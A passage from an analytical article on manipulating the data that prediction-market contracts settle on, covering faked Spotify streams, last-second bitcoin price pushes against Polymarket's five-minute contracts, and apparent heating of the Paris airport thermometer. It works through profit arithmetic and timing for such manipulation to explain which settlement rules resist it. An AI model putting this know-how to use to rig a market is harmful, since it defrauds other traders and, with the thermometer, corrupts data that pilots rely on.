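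Spotify has little financial reason to correct an old chart. Fake plays could cost it money mainly through royalties, but it says it does not pay royalties on manipulated streams, and it can withhold them after the chart is published. A trader whose contract depends on the chart needs the correction before the contract settles.

Under Kalshi's 2024 terms for the similar contract, later revisions to the chart would not have counted. The contract expires at the first 10 a.m. Eastern time after Spotify releases the chart, and it pays on what the chart shows at that moment. Kalshi used the same rule for another contract, with Spotify and Kworb as its sources. The rule is reasonable because traders need to know that a result is final, but anyone planning to fake streams can also use it to work out how long the fakes have to last. In this case they had to last from Monday until some time on Tuesday,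 and Spotify removed them on Wednesday.

Davies argues that Kalshi should have waited, and that waiting would have had almost no downside. He has a point about the timing. Earlier in June, he says, Kalshi had taken three days to pay out on Olivia Rodrigo and more than a week on Michael Jackson. The 2024 terms also let Kalshi review an outcome at its own discretion before settling a contract. But a delay may not have changed the result. Under those terms the deciding number was the one on the chart at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, and by Davies's own account that number never changed, so Kalshi would have had to overrule the chart as well as wait to pay the other side.

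The terms also affect what kind of manipulation this was. The 2024 filing defines the underlying quantity as the song's position on the chart. By that definition, the bots changed what people had bet on, and the chart was correct. If the contract was meant to measure what Americans were listening to, however, the fake streams were source tampering, because they changed the record of listening but not the listening itself.

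Music Business Worldwide reports that a source at Spotify told The Hollywood Reporter the company would add checks before it publishes its charts. Spotify also told both exchanges to stop displaying its logo and to say plainly that they were not its partners. Davies says that Kalshi stopped listing new Spotify contracts, though traders could still bet on the July contract late that month.

### Rules written for insiders

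The listed terms of the June contract barred people who worked for the source of the data and people with inside information from trading, but they did not bar people for controlling a network of bots. In *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) separate the risk that a trader misuses confidential information from what they call structural risk, the risk that the trader can influence the event.

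Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026), from an unrelated case, cites a rule against trading on any contract where the trader has "influence on the outcome of the underlying event". The rule is easy to apply to a politician betting on their own plans, but harder to apply in advance to a music chart, which anyone can influence for a few thousand dollars. The BETS OFF Act, a bill before Congress, would also be hard to apply to the Spotify chart. According to Gil, it would ban bets on events whose outcome "an individual knows or controls", and no single person controls the chart.

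The law can do more once manipulation has happened. *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading*, an analysis by the law firm Akin, says that traders could be liable for manipulation if they bet on an event they can influence and then act to influence it. A former lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission told Benzinga that the fake "Earrings" streams may have been a federal crime.

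The Fader thought Kalshi would probably reimburse the traders who lost. Davies wrote in late July that it had not, and that nobody at Kalshi had replied to him since Spotify confirmed the fraud. By early December 2026, no refund, criminal charge or disciplinary notice over "Earrings" had become public. *Kalshi Probes Trading Spike After Spotify Detects Song Chart Manipulation*, from PYMNTS, cites a Kalshi post of June 9, three weeks before the incident, which said the exchange had opened more than 150 investigations in the first quarter and made more than 20 referrals to law enforcement. Kalshi therefore does pursue some cases, and an undisclosed investigation of this one may still be under way.

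### Contracts on attention itself

Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara said in late April that trading in music contracts had passed $400 million in 2026. Castle, a company that sells protection against bots, describes other bets on online popularity in its blog post *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target?* These include contracts that settle on Twitch views, the number of people playing a game, public votes and crowdsourced rankings, including rankings of AI models. Castle points out that a trader can profit from inflating such a number without any connection to the platform or to the person whose popularity it measures.

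Many of these numbers may be legally safer to fake than Spotify's. Garbage Day notes that courts have punished people for faking streams, including a man convicted in March 2026 over a bot farm that played his AI-generated songs billions of times. Faking likes, followers or views is common and often breaks a platform's rules, but it rarely leads to prosecution. Garbage Day sees signs of fake viewers on Twitch every month, and reports that Instagram made its largest removal of bots in May 2026. Such a purge can correct counts that bots have inflated for months, but a contract that has already settled will have paid on the inflated count.

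Inside information is a separate danger with these contracts. In May 2026 the CFTC accused a Google engineer of using confidential data on the company's 2025 search rankings to bet on Polymarket, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Targets Alleged Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026). He allegedly traded on at least 23 contracts with near-perfect accuracy. The CFTC does not allege that he changed the rankings.

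In February 2026 Polymarket and Kaito, a company that analyses social media, introduced contracts on attention. Miguel (2026), in *Polymarket and Kaito Roll Out Attention Markets for ‘Mindshare’ Trading*, explains that they settle on two measures. "Mindshare" is how much people are discussing a subject, and "sentiment" is whether the discussion is positive or negative. Kaito calculates both with its own models from posts on X, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. In The Defiant's *Kaito and Polymarket Unveil 'Attention Markets'* (2026), Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, describes the contracts as a way to capture "what people are paying attention to".

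Two mindshare contracts were open on February 11. One, on Polymarket's own mindshare by March 31, had attracted more than $1.3 million in trading. Polymarket could raise its mindshare with an announcement, and people discussing the contract would raise it too. The other was on whether a mindshare score on crypto Twitter would reach a new all-time high by the same date. A single spike could decide that contract, as it could the bet on any daily chart in June.

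Miguel reports worries about purchased bot traffic and about traders who promote a subject because they have bet on it. He also asks who would settle disputes over Kaito's numbers. Because the counts were public, Davies could check "Earrings" against 200 other songs and compare the US with other countries. A score from a company's own models is harder for outsiders to check. According to Garbage Day, mindshare was so easy to manipulate that its makers changed the ranking system twice before they allowed betting on it.

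### Whether informed traders would correct the number

One could defend these contracts by extending Hanson and Oprea's argument about manipulated prices. On this view, if someone inflates a score, informed traders will notice and bet against it, and the manipulator will lose money to them. The earlier profit condition, n(b − p) − C, shows when this defence works.

Take an invented contract that pays $1 if a company's mindshare passes a certain level by March 31. It trades at 10 cents. For $5,000, a trader can buy enough fake posts to raise the chance of a payout to 90%. With 20,000 contracts, the expected profit is

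20,000 × (0.90 − 0.10) − 5,000 = $11,000.

Now suppose that sceptics spot the fake posts and bet heavily against the company. The price falls to 5 cents and the manipulator can buy 40,000 contracts. The expected profit becomes

40,000 × (0.90 − 0.05) − 5,000 = $29,000.

The sceptics are right that the interest is fake, but they lose because the contract pays on Kaito's score. Their bets have made the manipulation more profitable by lowering p and raising n.

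The result changes if Kaito is good at removing fake posts before settlement. If the posts raise the chance of a payout to only 10%, the same 40,000 contracts lose the manipulator $3,000 on average. Betting against inflated numbers is then a good idea, but Kaito's filter, not those bets, protects the contract.

Traders who expect the fakes to survive have an incentive to buy alongside the manipulator. That raises the price, and if it reaches 80 cents before the manipulator has bought anything, the profit on 20,000 contracts no longer covers the cost of the posts. But the price then estimates whether someone will rig the score, not what the market was supposed to measure. Traders could also fight back by inflating a rival subject's numbers, as in the contest that Ottaviani and Sørensen modelled.

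Davies's experience in June is a small real-world test of the defence. He was as well informed as any trader could be, with daily data on every song in the chart, and he had already bet against the suspicious ones. When he concluded that someone was faking streams, he became more worried about his bets, because they depended on whether Spotify's filters would work in time. Still, having money at stake gave him a reason to investigate and to warn both companies. His warning reached Kalshi before the payout, while the exchange could still have started a review.

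## Five-minute bitcoin contracts: settlement on a price that traders could push

A trader can move the price of bitcoin just by buying some, while someone faking streams has to get past Spotify's filters. From February to August 2026, Polymarket settled a new contract every five minutes on whether bitcoin's price had risen, and it read the price at a single instant.

In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) compared Polymarket's public trading records with trading on Binance, the exchange with the highest bitcoin trading volume. They found bursts of one-sided bitcoin trading in the last ten seconds before settlement. The bursts were absent before the contract launched and largely stopped once Polymarket began settling on an average price. This is strong evidence that some traders pushed the price to win bets. Who those traders were and how much they made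 is less certain, because Dai and colleagues identified the suspected manipulators by their profits.

### A bet on the next five minutes

The contract paid $1 to holders of "Up" if bitcoin ended a five-minute cycle at or above its starting price, or to holders of "Down" if it ended lower. Cycles ran back to back, day and night, so Polymarket settled 288 of these contracts a day. Trading began on February 12, 2026. Similar fifteen-minute and four-hour contracts had been open since October 2025.

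Polymarket settled the contracts on a price feed from Chainlink, a network that supplies outside data to blockchains. Several data providers each average bitcoin's price across many exchanges, giving larger trades more weight. Independent operators each take the median of those averages, and Chainlink publishes the median of the operators' figures. Polymarket compared one reading at the start of the cycle with one at the end.

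Pushing bitcoin's price on Binance also moves it on other exchanges, so the push can reach this feed even though a median ignores a single wrong price. Traders buy on the cheaper exchange and sell on the more expensive one, which keeps prices on the main exchanges very close together. Dai and colleagues found that Chainlink's price was usually about 2.5 basis points (0.025%) below Binance's, and that this gap changed little during a cycle.

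Binance's closing price matched the contract's outcome least often when bitcoin barely moved. In the fifth of cycles with the smallest moves, under 1.8 basis points, it was on the winning side of the starting price only 61% of the time. When the move exceeded about 13 basis points, it was on the winning side every time. A push that moved the price just past the starting price could therefore fail, but a somewhat larger one was reliable.

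In half of all cycles, bitcoin's price moved by less than 6.6 basis points, or about $53 when bitcoin trades at $80,000.

### Buying the contract, then the bitcoin

Suppose a trader has bought Up contracts and bitcoin is slightly below its starting price with ten seconds left. The trader buys bitcoin on Binance until the price rises above the starting price, collects $1 per contract, and then sells the bitcoin. The cost of interference, C in the earlier profit condition, is only what the trader loses by selling the bitcoin for less than they paid, plus fees.

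In cycles with the strongest upward pushes, the suspected manipulators together held about 8,800 Up contracts on average, and net purchases of bitcoin in the last ten seconds came to about $1.7 million. If those purchases turned a certain loss into a certain win, the holders gained $8,800, about 0.5% of the money spent on bitcoin. A 0.1% loss on the bitcoin would have been $1,700.

This is outcome influence, because the price of bitcoin really did rise and Chainlink reported it correctly.

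The economists Kumar and Seppi (1992) had described the same trade decades earlier in *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"*. They modelled futures contracts that settle in cash, where the loser pays the difference in price instead of delivering goods. Cash settlement prevents the older trick of hoarding the goods so that sellers cannot deliver them, but they showed that a trader with no special information could still profit by buying futures and then buying the underlying asset as the futures settled.

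Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, found signs that traders were pushing the price at which VIX contracts settled. The VIX is an index of expected volatility that the exchange operator Cboe calculates from S&P 500 option prices. When contracts on the VIX settled, trading jumped in the options used in the calculation but not in other S&P 500 options. Griffin and Shams tested whether hedging could explain the pattern and concluded that manipulation explained it better.

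The bitcoin contract pays all or nothing, like MDEX's binary option on *Takers*, whereas a VIX future pays in proportion to the index. When bitcoin is trading close to its price at the start of the five minutes, a move of one basis point can change the payout by the full dollar.

### Why a manipulator pushes only sometimes

Dai and colleagues built a model in which bitcoin is really worth either σ more or σ less than its starting price, with equal probability. Orders then arrive one at a time:

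1. Somebody buys an Up contract. With probability q the buyer is a manipulator, who does not know bitcoin's true value. Otherwise it is an ordinary trader.
2. Somebody buys or sells one unit of bitcoin. With probability π this person knows the true value. Otherwise the order is random.
3. One more bitcoin order arrives just before settlement. If the manipulator bought the contract, only the manipulator can trade here. Otherwise the order comes from the same mix of people as in step 2.
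4. The contract settles on the bitcoin price, plus or minus a small random error of at most ε.

Market makers, the dealers who post prices for others to trade at, set the bitcoin price to its expected value given the orders so far. With the starting price set to zero, the price moves to σπ if the order in step 2 is a purchase and to −σπ if it is a sale.

After a purchase, the Up contract is already going to pay, so the manipulator does nothing. After a sale, the manipulator can buy bitcoin at the market maker's asking price, A, which then becomes the price that the contract settles on. The push is worthwhile if

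increase in the chance of a $1 payout > A + σπ.

The right-hand side is the amount by which the manipulator overpays for bitcoin. If the manipulator always pushes after a sale, the asking price is

A = −σπq / [q + (1 − q)(1 − π²)/2].

When q is zero, A is zero, because a late purchase cancels the earlier sale. As q rises, market makers increasingly suspect that a late purchase is only a push and carries no information, so they raise the price less. Pushing then costs the manipulator less, but the reduced effect on the price outweighs what it saves. The manipulator therefore does best by entering only occasionally.

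Dai and colleagues use σ = 1, π = 0.3 and ε = 0.1 as an illustration. With these values, their formulas imply that the manipulator should enter about 4% of the time, which makes A about −0.026. After a sale, a push costs 27 cents and raises the chance of a payout from zero to 37%, for a net gain of about 10 cents. Averaged over both cases, and after paying 50 cents for the contract, the manipulator makes about 5 cents per entry. If the manipulator entered more than about 8% of the time, the profit would disappear.

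In this example, the asking price after a sale is −0.026 instead of zero. People buying bitcoin for ordinary reasons get a slightly better price, so the bitcoin market is more liquid. But its price is less informative, because the manipulator has taken the place of a trader who might have known bitcoin's true value, and because market makers respond less to late purchases by traders who do know it.

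This manipulation costs the ordinary buyer of an Up contract money. Without a manipulator, a sale followed by a purchase returns bitcoin to its starting price, and the contract has an even chance of paying out. With a manipulator, the same two orders leave bitcoin slightly below that price, and the chance is 37%. Over all possible orders, the chance of a payout falls from 50% to 47%, but the contract still costs 50 cents. The buyer loses on average even in cycles where the manipulator stays out, because market makers cannot tell that nobody is manipulating the price.

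With these values, only about 7% of ordinary traders' losses become the manipulator's profit, while 20% covers what the manipulator overpays for bitcoin and 73% goes to Polymarket's market maker. The market maker's share depends on the model's rule that it cannot quote a selling price below its buying price, which makes it charge 50 cents for a contract worth less. The market maker's gain disappears if an even number of bitcoin orders arrive between the manipulator's entry and the final order, so it is not a reliable prediction about real market makers.

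The model's more useful prediction is that longer contracts should give manipulators fewer opportunities. A push can change the result only if earlier purchases and sales have nearly cancelled out. With π = 0.3, the chance of this is 46% after two orders, 15% after ten and 3.5% after thirty.

### The last ten seconds

The main data cover February 12 to April 8, 2026. In the median five-minute cycle, traders exchanged about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket, each with a possible payout of $1, and $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance. The bitcoin market was thus 30 times as large, but manipulation could still be profitable because a manipulator has to outweigh only the trading in the few seconds before the price reading.

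For each ten-second interval, Dai and colleagues measured net order flow, the difference between purchases and sales by traders who accepted posted prices. They compared the last ten seconds of each cycle with its first 250 seconds, and then with the same intervals between July and October 2025, before these contracts existed. Relative to that baseline, net order flow in the last ten seconds was 50% higher, price changes were 15% larger, and the amount of bitcoin on offer near the current price was 5% higher.

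Something else about Binance could have changed between the two periods, so a better test compares cycles within the same two months. In about 6% of them, the Up contract traded between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds left, so a small push could easily have decided the outcome. Ordinary bitcoin traders have no reason to care whether a bet on Polymarket is close, yet the late rise in net order flow was 3.9 times as large in these near-even cycles as in the rest.

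In near-even cycles, market makers on Binance offered about 19% more bitcoin near the current price, as the model predicts. Market makers on Polymarket offered about 64% fewer contracts near the current price, which makes sense if they feared selling to someone who was about to change the result.

A push reflects no news about bitcoin's value, so the price should move back afterwards. On average, about 10% of the price change in the last ten seconds of a cycle reversed in the following ten seconds, and about 25% did in near-even cycles. Before the contracts launched, there was no such reversal. The cryptocurrency news site Unchained reported that the price "typically reverted within ten seconds", which overstates the result, because most of the average move lasted longer. These cycles therefore probably contained a good deal of ordinary trading as well as pushes.

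### Near-certain bets that lost

To study outcomes, Dai and colleagues selected the 10% of cycles in which the final burst of trading was largest compared with a typical ten seconds earlier in the same cycle. In each of these 1,613 high-push cycles, the final burst was at least 16 times the typical amount. They call these "manipulated cycles", but the cut-off is a convention that would have selected a tenth of all cycles even if nobody had pushed the price.

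Still, the high-push cycles look like good opportunities for manipulation. Nearly 19% were near even, compared with 4% of the others, although the selection used no data from Polymarket. They were also more common overnight and at weekends, when less money moves the price. (Some of that is built into the measure, because a large order stands out more when other trading is light.)

A side priced at 90 cents or more with ten seconds left lost 1% of the time in normal cycles, but 34% of the time in high-push cycles where the late bitcoin trading went against it. A trader who bought the other side for 5 cents and won a third of those bets would get back nearly seven times the stake.

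The comparison does not prove that anybody was trying to change the result. Sudden bad news would also cause heavy selling in the last ten seconds and make Up lose. In 300 of the 604 high-push cycles with a favourite at 90 cents or more, the late trading was in the favourite's direction, and under the model, a manipulator has no reason to trade that way. Some holders may have been defending a winning bet against an expected push, but many of those bursts were probably not manipulation.

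### Could the trading have been hedging?

A market maker who has sold Up contracts loses money if bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying bitcoin. If many market makers did this just before settlement, their purchases could unintentionally push the price above the level at which Up contracts pay out.

Dai and colleagues first reply that there was little to hedge in the cases that matter most, because a contract priced above 90 cents is nearly decided and its value hardly responds to the price of bitcoin. This argument is weaker than it looks, because even tiny moves in bitcoin matter so close to settlement. Between May and August, the standard deviation of bitcoin's price change over the last ten seconds was 2.1 basis points. If such changes follow a bell curve, a 90-cent contract gains or loses about 8 cents for each basis point that bitcoin moves. Fully hedging 1,350 of those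 contracts would take about $1.1 million of bitcoin, not far from the $1.7 million that traders bought in the average upward push.

Their point about timing is better. In cycles with upward pushes, market makers steadily built up a short position in Up contracts (they would lose if Up won), which reached about 1,350 contracts just before the last ten seconds. If the market makers had been hedging as they went, bitcoin purchases would have risen steadily too. Instead, net purchases on Binance were still close to zero after 215 seconds, and most of the buying came in the last ten seconds.

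Dai and colleagues argue that the sums involved make it implausible that a market maker would wait to hedge until the end, when the contract is most sensitive to bitcoin's price. A short position of 1,350 contracts can lose at most $1,350. Hedging it by trading $1.7 million of bitcoin could easily cost that much, since fees and losses would only have to reach 0.08%. Some of the late trading may have been hedging, but most of it very likely was not.

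### Choosing the manipulators by their profits

Polymarket's records show every wallet's bets, but Binance does not reveal who bought bitcoin, so Dai and colleagues could not match a bet with a push. They called a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five high-push cycles and made at least $2,000 in total from those cycles. Of 243,155 wallets, 821 qualified. They classed another 227 as market makers based on how they traded, and the other 242,107 as retail or other traders.

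| Group | Wallets | Total in 1,613 high-push cycles | Total in 14,460 other cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected manipulators | 821 | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Retail and other traders | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

With so many wallets, some would make $2,000 in high-push cycles through luck alone and pass this test. Fast traders who noticed a push on Binance and bought the winning side would also pass, even if they took no part in the push. Dai and colleagues point out that the 821 wallets roughly broke even in other cycles, which suggests that they had no general skill. But wallets selected for good luck in high-push cycles would be expected to do about the same.

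They also tried 20 combinations of the two thresholds, and the suspected manipulators' gains ranged from $4.1 million to $10.0 million. The result therefore does not depend on the exact cut-offs, but every combination still selects traders who won. The retail loss has the same weakness, because taking the biggest winners out of any group makes the rest look worse. Taken together, everybody except the market makers gained $0.6 million in the high-push cycles.

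The $8.2 million also leaves out Polymarket's fees and whatever the manipulators lost on bitcoin. Across the 1,613 cycles, net order flow in the last ten seconds was about $2.8 billion. If the 821 wallets' owners had done all of this trading, an average loss of 0.3% would have erased their winnings. The losses were probably smaller, since the price moved only a few basis points, but fees could have taken a sizeable share of the winnings.

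None of this affects the findings about bitcoin trading, because they do not depend on which wallets made money. The late burst, its concentration in near-even cycles, the partial reversal and the defeats of near-certain favourites all support the conclusion that somebody was pushing the price. The wallet data give only a rough estimate of the profit.

### Fifteen-minute contracts

The model implies that pushes should matter less in longer contracts. To test this, Dai and colleagues studied the fifteen-minute contract between October 2025 and February 2026, before the five-minute version launched. They compared quarter hours with other five-minute marks, then subtracted the same difference measured before Polymarket's contracts existed, because automatic trading programs often act on the quarter hour anyway.

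Net order flow in the last ten seconds rose by about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract. The paper reports no detectable increase in price changes and no extra reversal. The contract with the smaller rise was Polymarket's most heavily traded of its kind at the time, so the prize was large enough to attract manipulators.

The longer horizon probably explains only part of the difference. A randomly moving price typically strays from its starting point in proportion to the square root of time, so tripling a contract's length should make near-even finishes about 1.7 times rarer. The data fit this well, since 3.8% of fifteen-minute contracts were near even ten seconds before the end, compared with about 6% of five-minute ones. This drop is too small to explain why the late burst was only a seventh as large in fifteen-minute contracts.

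In five-minute contracts, the late rise in order flow was 3.9 times as large when the contract was near even as when it was not. In fifteen-minute contracts, it was only 27% larger. In the model, though, a manipulator who can still change the result pushes the price regardless of how long the contract has run. Perhaps few traders had yet learned to do this.

Results from after February 12 support that explanation. In that period, a five-minute and a fifteen-minute contract settled together at every quarter hour. In 132 cases only the fifteen-minute contract was near even, and the late burst was about three times as large as when neither contract was near even. The price also fell back more afterwards. Traders therefore seem to have pushed the price for fifteen-minute contracts too, once they had practice, so a longer contract should offer less protection than the 7% figure suggests.

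### What changed when Polymarket averaged the price

The study's first version appeared in July 2026. Its main recommendation, according to Unchained, was a longer settlement window. Polymarket kept the five-minute contract, but on August 7 it began settling on a time-weighted average price over the last 30 seconds, and on August 14 it extended that window to 60 seconds. It calculated the starting price the same way.

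Suppose a push raises bitcoin by x basis points for the last ten seconds of the window. The average rises by

(50 × 0 + 10 × x) / 60 = x/6.

If a contract settles on a single reading and bitcoin would otherwise finish 3 basis points below the line, a trader has to lift the price by 3 basis points for an instant. If it settles on a one-minute average that would otherwise be 3 basis points below the line, the trader has to lift the price by 18 basis points for ten seconds, or hold it 3 basis points higher for the full minute while other traders sell at the inflated price.

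Averaging also removes most of the uncertainty before the last ten seconds, because five-sixths of the settlement price is already fixed by then. The share of contracts still near even odds at that point fell from 4.0% to 0.4%.

Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change (May 20 to August 6) with 79 days under the 60-second average (August 14 to October 31). They took the favourite's price ten seconds before settlement in the first period and 60 seconds before in the second. The table shows how often the less likely side won, with and without a large burst of late bitcoin trading in its favour.

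| Favourite's price | Single reading: normal cycles | Single reading: late push for the underdog | 60-second average: normal cycles | 60-second average: late push for the underdog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 40.4% | 66.3% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| 60–70 cents | 32.2% | 58.8% | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| 70–80 cents | 18.5% | 49.4% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| 80–90 cents | 10.2% | 49.2% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| 90 cents or more | 0.7% | 27.1% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

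Once the contracts settled on an average price, late bursts of trading stopped helping the underdog. But averaging would have had much the same effect on a burst caused by news, so the table shows that the new rule worked and not why people had been trading.

The change on Binance is more revealing. Before the switch, net order flow in the last ten seconds was still 30% above the 2025 baseline. Afterwards it was 13% above, and prices no longer moved more than usual. The late rise in order flow had been 3.3 times as large in near-even cycles as in other cycles, but after the switch there was no detectable difference. The new settlement rule on Polymarket gave people trading on bitcoin news no reason to trade differently, so much of the late trading must have been connected with the contract. Market makers who were hedging would also have had a reason to change, so the arguments about timing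 and cost are still needed.

The profits of suspected manipulators fell even more sharply. Dai and colleagues reapplied their profit rule to the 79 days before the switch and found 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in high-push cycles. In the 79 days after it, 323 of these wallets were still trading the contract, and the group's profit in high-push cycles was only $8,000, or about $6 a cycle, down from $3,168.

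Some of that fall would have happened anyway. People chosen for winning in one period usually do worse in the next, because some of them were lucky. A cleaner test would be to choose wallets by their profits from February to April and follow them from May to August, when Polymarket still used a single reading. If those wallets kept winning in high-push cycles, luck would be a poor explanation for their profits.

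The period after the switch gives a rough estimate of how much the selection matters. Dai and colleagues also applied the profit rule to the tenth of cycles in that period with the largest net order flow over the whole final minute. The rule picked out 184 wallets that had made $1.1 million, although these cycles showed no other sign of unusual profits. Trading per cycle had fallen by 37% since the earlier period, so the equivalent figure at the old volume would be about $1.8 million, roughly a quarter of the $7.4 million. This suggests that selection explains some of the earlier profit but not most of it.

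Dai and colleagues also used these cycles to look for manipulators who had adapted by pushing for the full minute. Underdogs facing favourites priced at 90 cents or more won 8.8% of the time when the minute's trading favoured them, compared with 1.8% in normal cycles. But news could explain that, and winners took about as much money from losers as usual, roughly 13 cents per dollar traded compared with 12 cents in other cycles. The extra trading early in the minute was also no larger when the contract was near even. The researchers therefore found little evidence that manipulators had adapted in this way, at least in the first eleven weeks.

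## The Paris airport thermometer and pressure on those who keep the record

The traders who pushed bitcoin before settlement moved its real price, but in April 2026 Polymarket's contracts on the temperature in Paris appear to have paid out on a rise that occurred only at the sensor. On two evenings, the reading from a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport jumped, and people with long-shot bets won. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the thermometer and filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering.

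Bettors can also pressure or pay the people who keep records. In March 2026 bettors threatened a journalist to try to make him change a report of a missile strike, and in November 2025 someone made a false edit to a war map that Polymarket used for settlement. These cases and the Paris thermometer case are examples of source tampering, or attempts at it, rather than outcome influence, because the war and the weather themselves did not change.

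### One station, one reading

For each city and day, Polymarket divides the possible maximum temperatures into ranges, usually 7 to 11, and offers a contract on each. Exactly one contract pays $1. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) reports 2,189 of these daily events in ten cities between December 2025 and July 2026, with more than 8.5 million trades.

The Paris contracts settled in whole degrees Celsius on figures from the website Weather Underground. The April 14 contract used the highest temperature "recorded for all times on this day" at the Charles de Gaulle station, according to the rules reproduced by Struct. Polymarket had to wait until the day's data were final before settling. Later revisions did not count, according to the rules of a similar April contract on Orrery, a site that tracks these listings. Kalshi's 2024 terms for Spotify charts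 also excluded later revisions.

### Two warm evenings

On April 6 the temperature at the airport had been around 18°C all afternoon. At about 7 p.m. it suddenly rose to 22°C and then fell back, as Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report. Members of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, noticed the jump that evening. An account less than a month old had won nearly $14,000 from a $735 bet, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. (DL News says the bet was on 21°C, and Kennedy and colleagues say 22°C.)

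The second jump, on April 15, was stranger. The temperature peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports these figures and an abrupt drop in humidity at about the same time. Warming air without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity, so the drop fits a heat source near the sensor better than a hacker altering only the temperature reading.

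One trader, "xX25Xx", staked $119 that day and made a profit of $21,398, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Insurance Journal describes what seems to be the same bet, placed against 18°C being the day's maximum. The trader must have paid about half a cent per contract, so the market price implied a more than 99% chance that the maximum would be 18°C. That price would make sense in the evening, once the day's peak seemed to have passed.

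In the earlier profit condition, n is then about 21,500 and p is 0.0055. Anyone who could make the win certain could have spent over $21,000 on interference and still made a profit. Heating a thermometer costs almost nothing, though it carries a risk of prosecution.

The evidence against this trader is circumstantial. The French analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the bet was 20 times the trader's typical wager, and the trader deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. But the typical wager was only about $6, and someone who regularly bets on long shots will occasionally win. A trader watching the station's data could also have bought after the jump began, before others noticed. This may be how another account turned $500 into a little over $3,000 by betting on 22°C the same day. It paid about 17 cents per contract, which is a high price if the temperature was still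 17°C.

Traders bet about $1.4 million on the two days' contracts, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount for Paris that month. Some of that money may have arrived after the jumps, as traders argued about the result.

### The complaint and the hair dryer

Météo-France told DL News that it based its complaint on sensor data and "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". This is the best evidence of tampering, because the agency's technicians had inspected the station. The agency did not say what the technicians found, how anyone raised the reading, or whether the culprit had placed a bet.

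Data from neighbouring stations support the complaint. Ruben Hallali, a former Météo-France meteorologist who was among those who reported the airport readings, told DL News that the jump was "absent from every neighbouring observation". He was already monitoring the airport station because his company certifies weather data for insurance policies, including some for clients there.

The hair dryer story in many headlines began as speculation on internet forums, where other people suggested a lighter. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) calls it unverified. Hallali said that holding a portable heat source near the sensor for a few minutes would be enough, which makes the story plausible but is not evidence that it happened. He also said the heat would leave no obvious trace, so a hair dryer alone might not explain the physical findings.

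The French gambling regulator, ANJ, reports in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) that the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on May 4. ANJ says the case revealed that Polymarket did not verify the identities of its French and European users, which makes it harder to find out who placed a bet. In July, ANJ ordered internet providers to block the site for promoting illegal gambling. By early December 2026, no arrest or official finding about the thermometer had become public.

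On April 19 Polymarket began settling the Paris contracts on a station at another airport, Le Bourget. Mealha reports that Polymarket neither cancelled the earlier contracts nor refunded the losing bets. The new contracts had the same weakness as the old ones. Orrery's *Highest temperature in Paris on August 7?* shows that they still paid on the highest reading at a single station.

Tampering with an airport thermometer can also harm people who have never placed a bet. Hallali pointed out that pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's data for take-offs, landings and choosing a runway.

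### Maximum, median and mean

A daily maximum is easy to falsify because it depends on only one reading. If that reading is false, later readings cannot lower the maximum.

The *Fiche climatologique*, Météo-France's climate summary for the Charles de Gaulle station, gives April an average daily high of 15.8°C and an average temperature of 11.2°C. On a hypothetical day that matches both figures, two nearby stations reach highs of 15.6°C and 16.1°C. The airport's thermometer takes a reading every minute. In the evening, when the true temperature is 13°C, someone heats the thermometer to 22°C for 12 minutes.

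The false readings are 9 degrees too high, and there are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the airport's daily mean rises by

12 × 9 / 1,440 = 0.075°C.

| Settlement figure | True value | With the false readings | Whole degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum at the airport | 15.8°C | 22.0°C | 16 becomes 22 |
| Median of the three stations' maximums | 15.8°C | 16.1°C | stays at 16 |
| Mean at the airport | 11.2°C | 11.275°C | stays at 11 |

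A single false minute would have raised the day's maximum as much as the 12 false minutes did. To raise the day's mean by one degree, the tamperer would have had to keep the sensor 9 degrees too warm for 160 minutes, because the mean spreads a false reading over the whole day. Averaging the bitcoin price over a minute similarly weakened the late pushes that Dai and colleagues studied.

However hot one thermometer gets, the median of the three stations' maximums stays between those of the other two. This works because heating one sensor does not warm the others, whereas a price push on one bitcoin exchange spread to the others.

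The mean and the median can still fail when the true value is close to a rounding boundary. If the three stations' true maximums were 15.3°C, 15.4°C and 15.6°C, heating the first would raise the median from 15.4°C to 15.6°C and change the result from 15 to 16. But the tamperer would have to wait for such a day and could move the result by only one degree. Winning a long shot on 22°C would require heating a second station.

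The mean is also less useful to people who bet on the day's high, because they want to know how hot the afternoon was. A contract could instead use the highest hourly average. In the example, the hour with the false readings averages 14.8°C, probably too low to exceed the warmest hour of the afternoon.

Brief tampering can raise a day's maximum temperature but not lower it, because lowering it would require cooling the sensor for the whole warm part of the day. The best time to raise it is the evening, when the tamperer knows what reading to beat and bets on higher ranges cost almost nothing.

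### Threats over a missile report

On March 10, 2026, an Iranian missile struck woodland outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, and hurt nobody. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported it in a short post. A Polymarket contract paid people who had bet "Yes" if Iran struck Israeli soil that day, but an intercepted missile did not count, even if its debris landed in Israel. People who had bet "No" could therefore still win if the explosion had come from debris.

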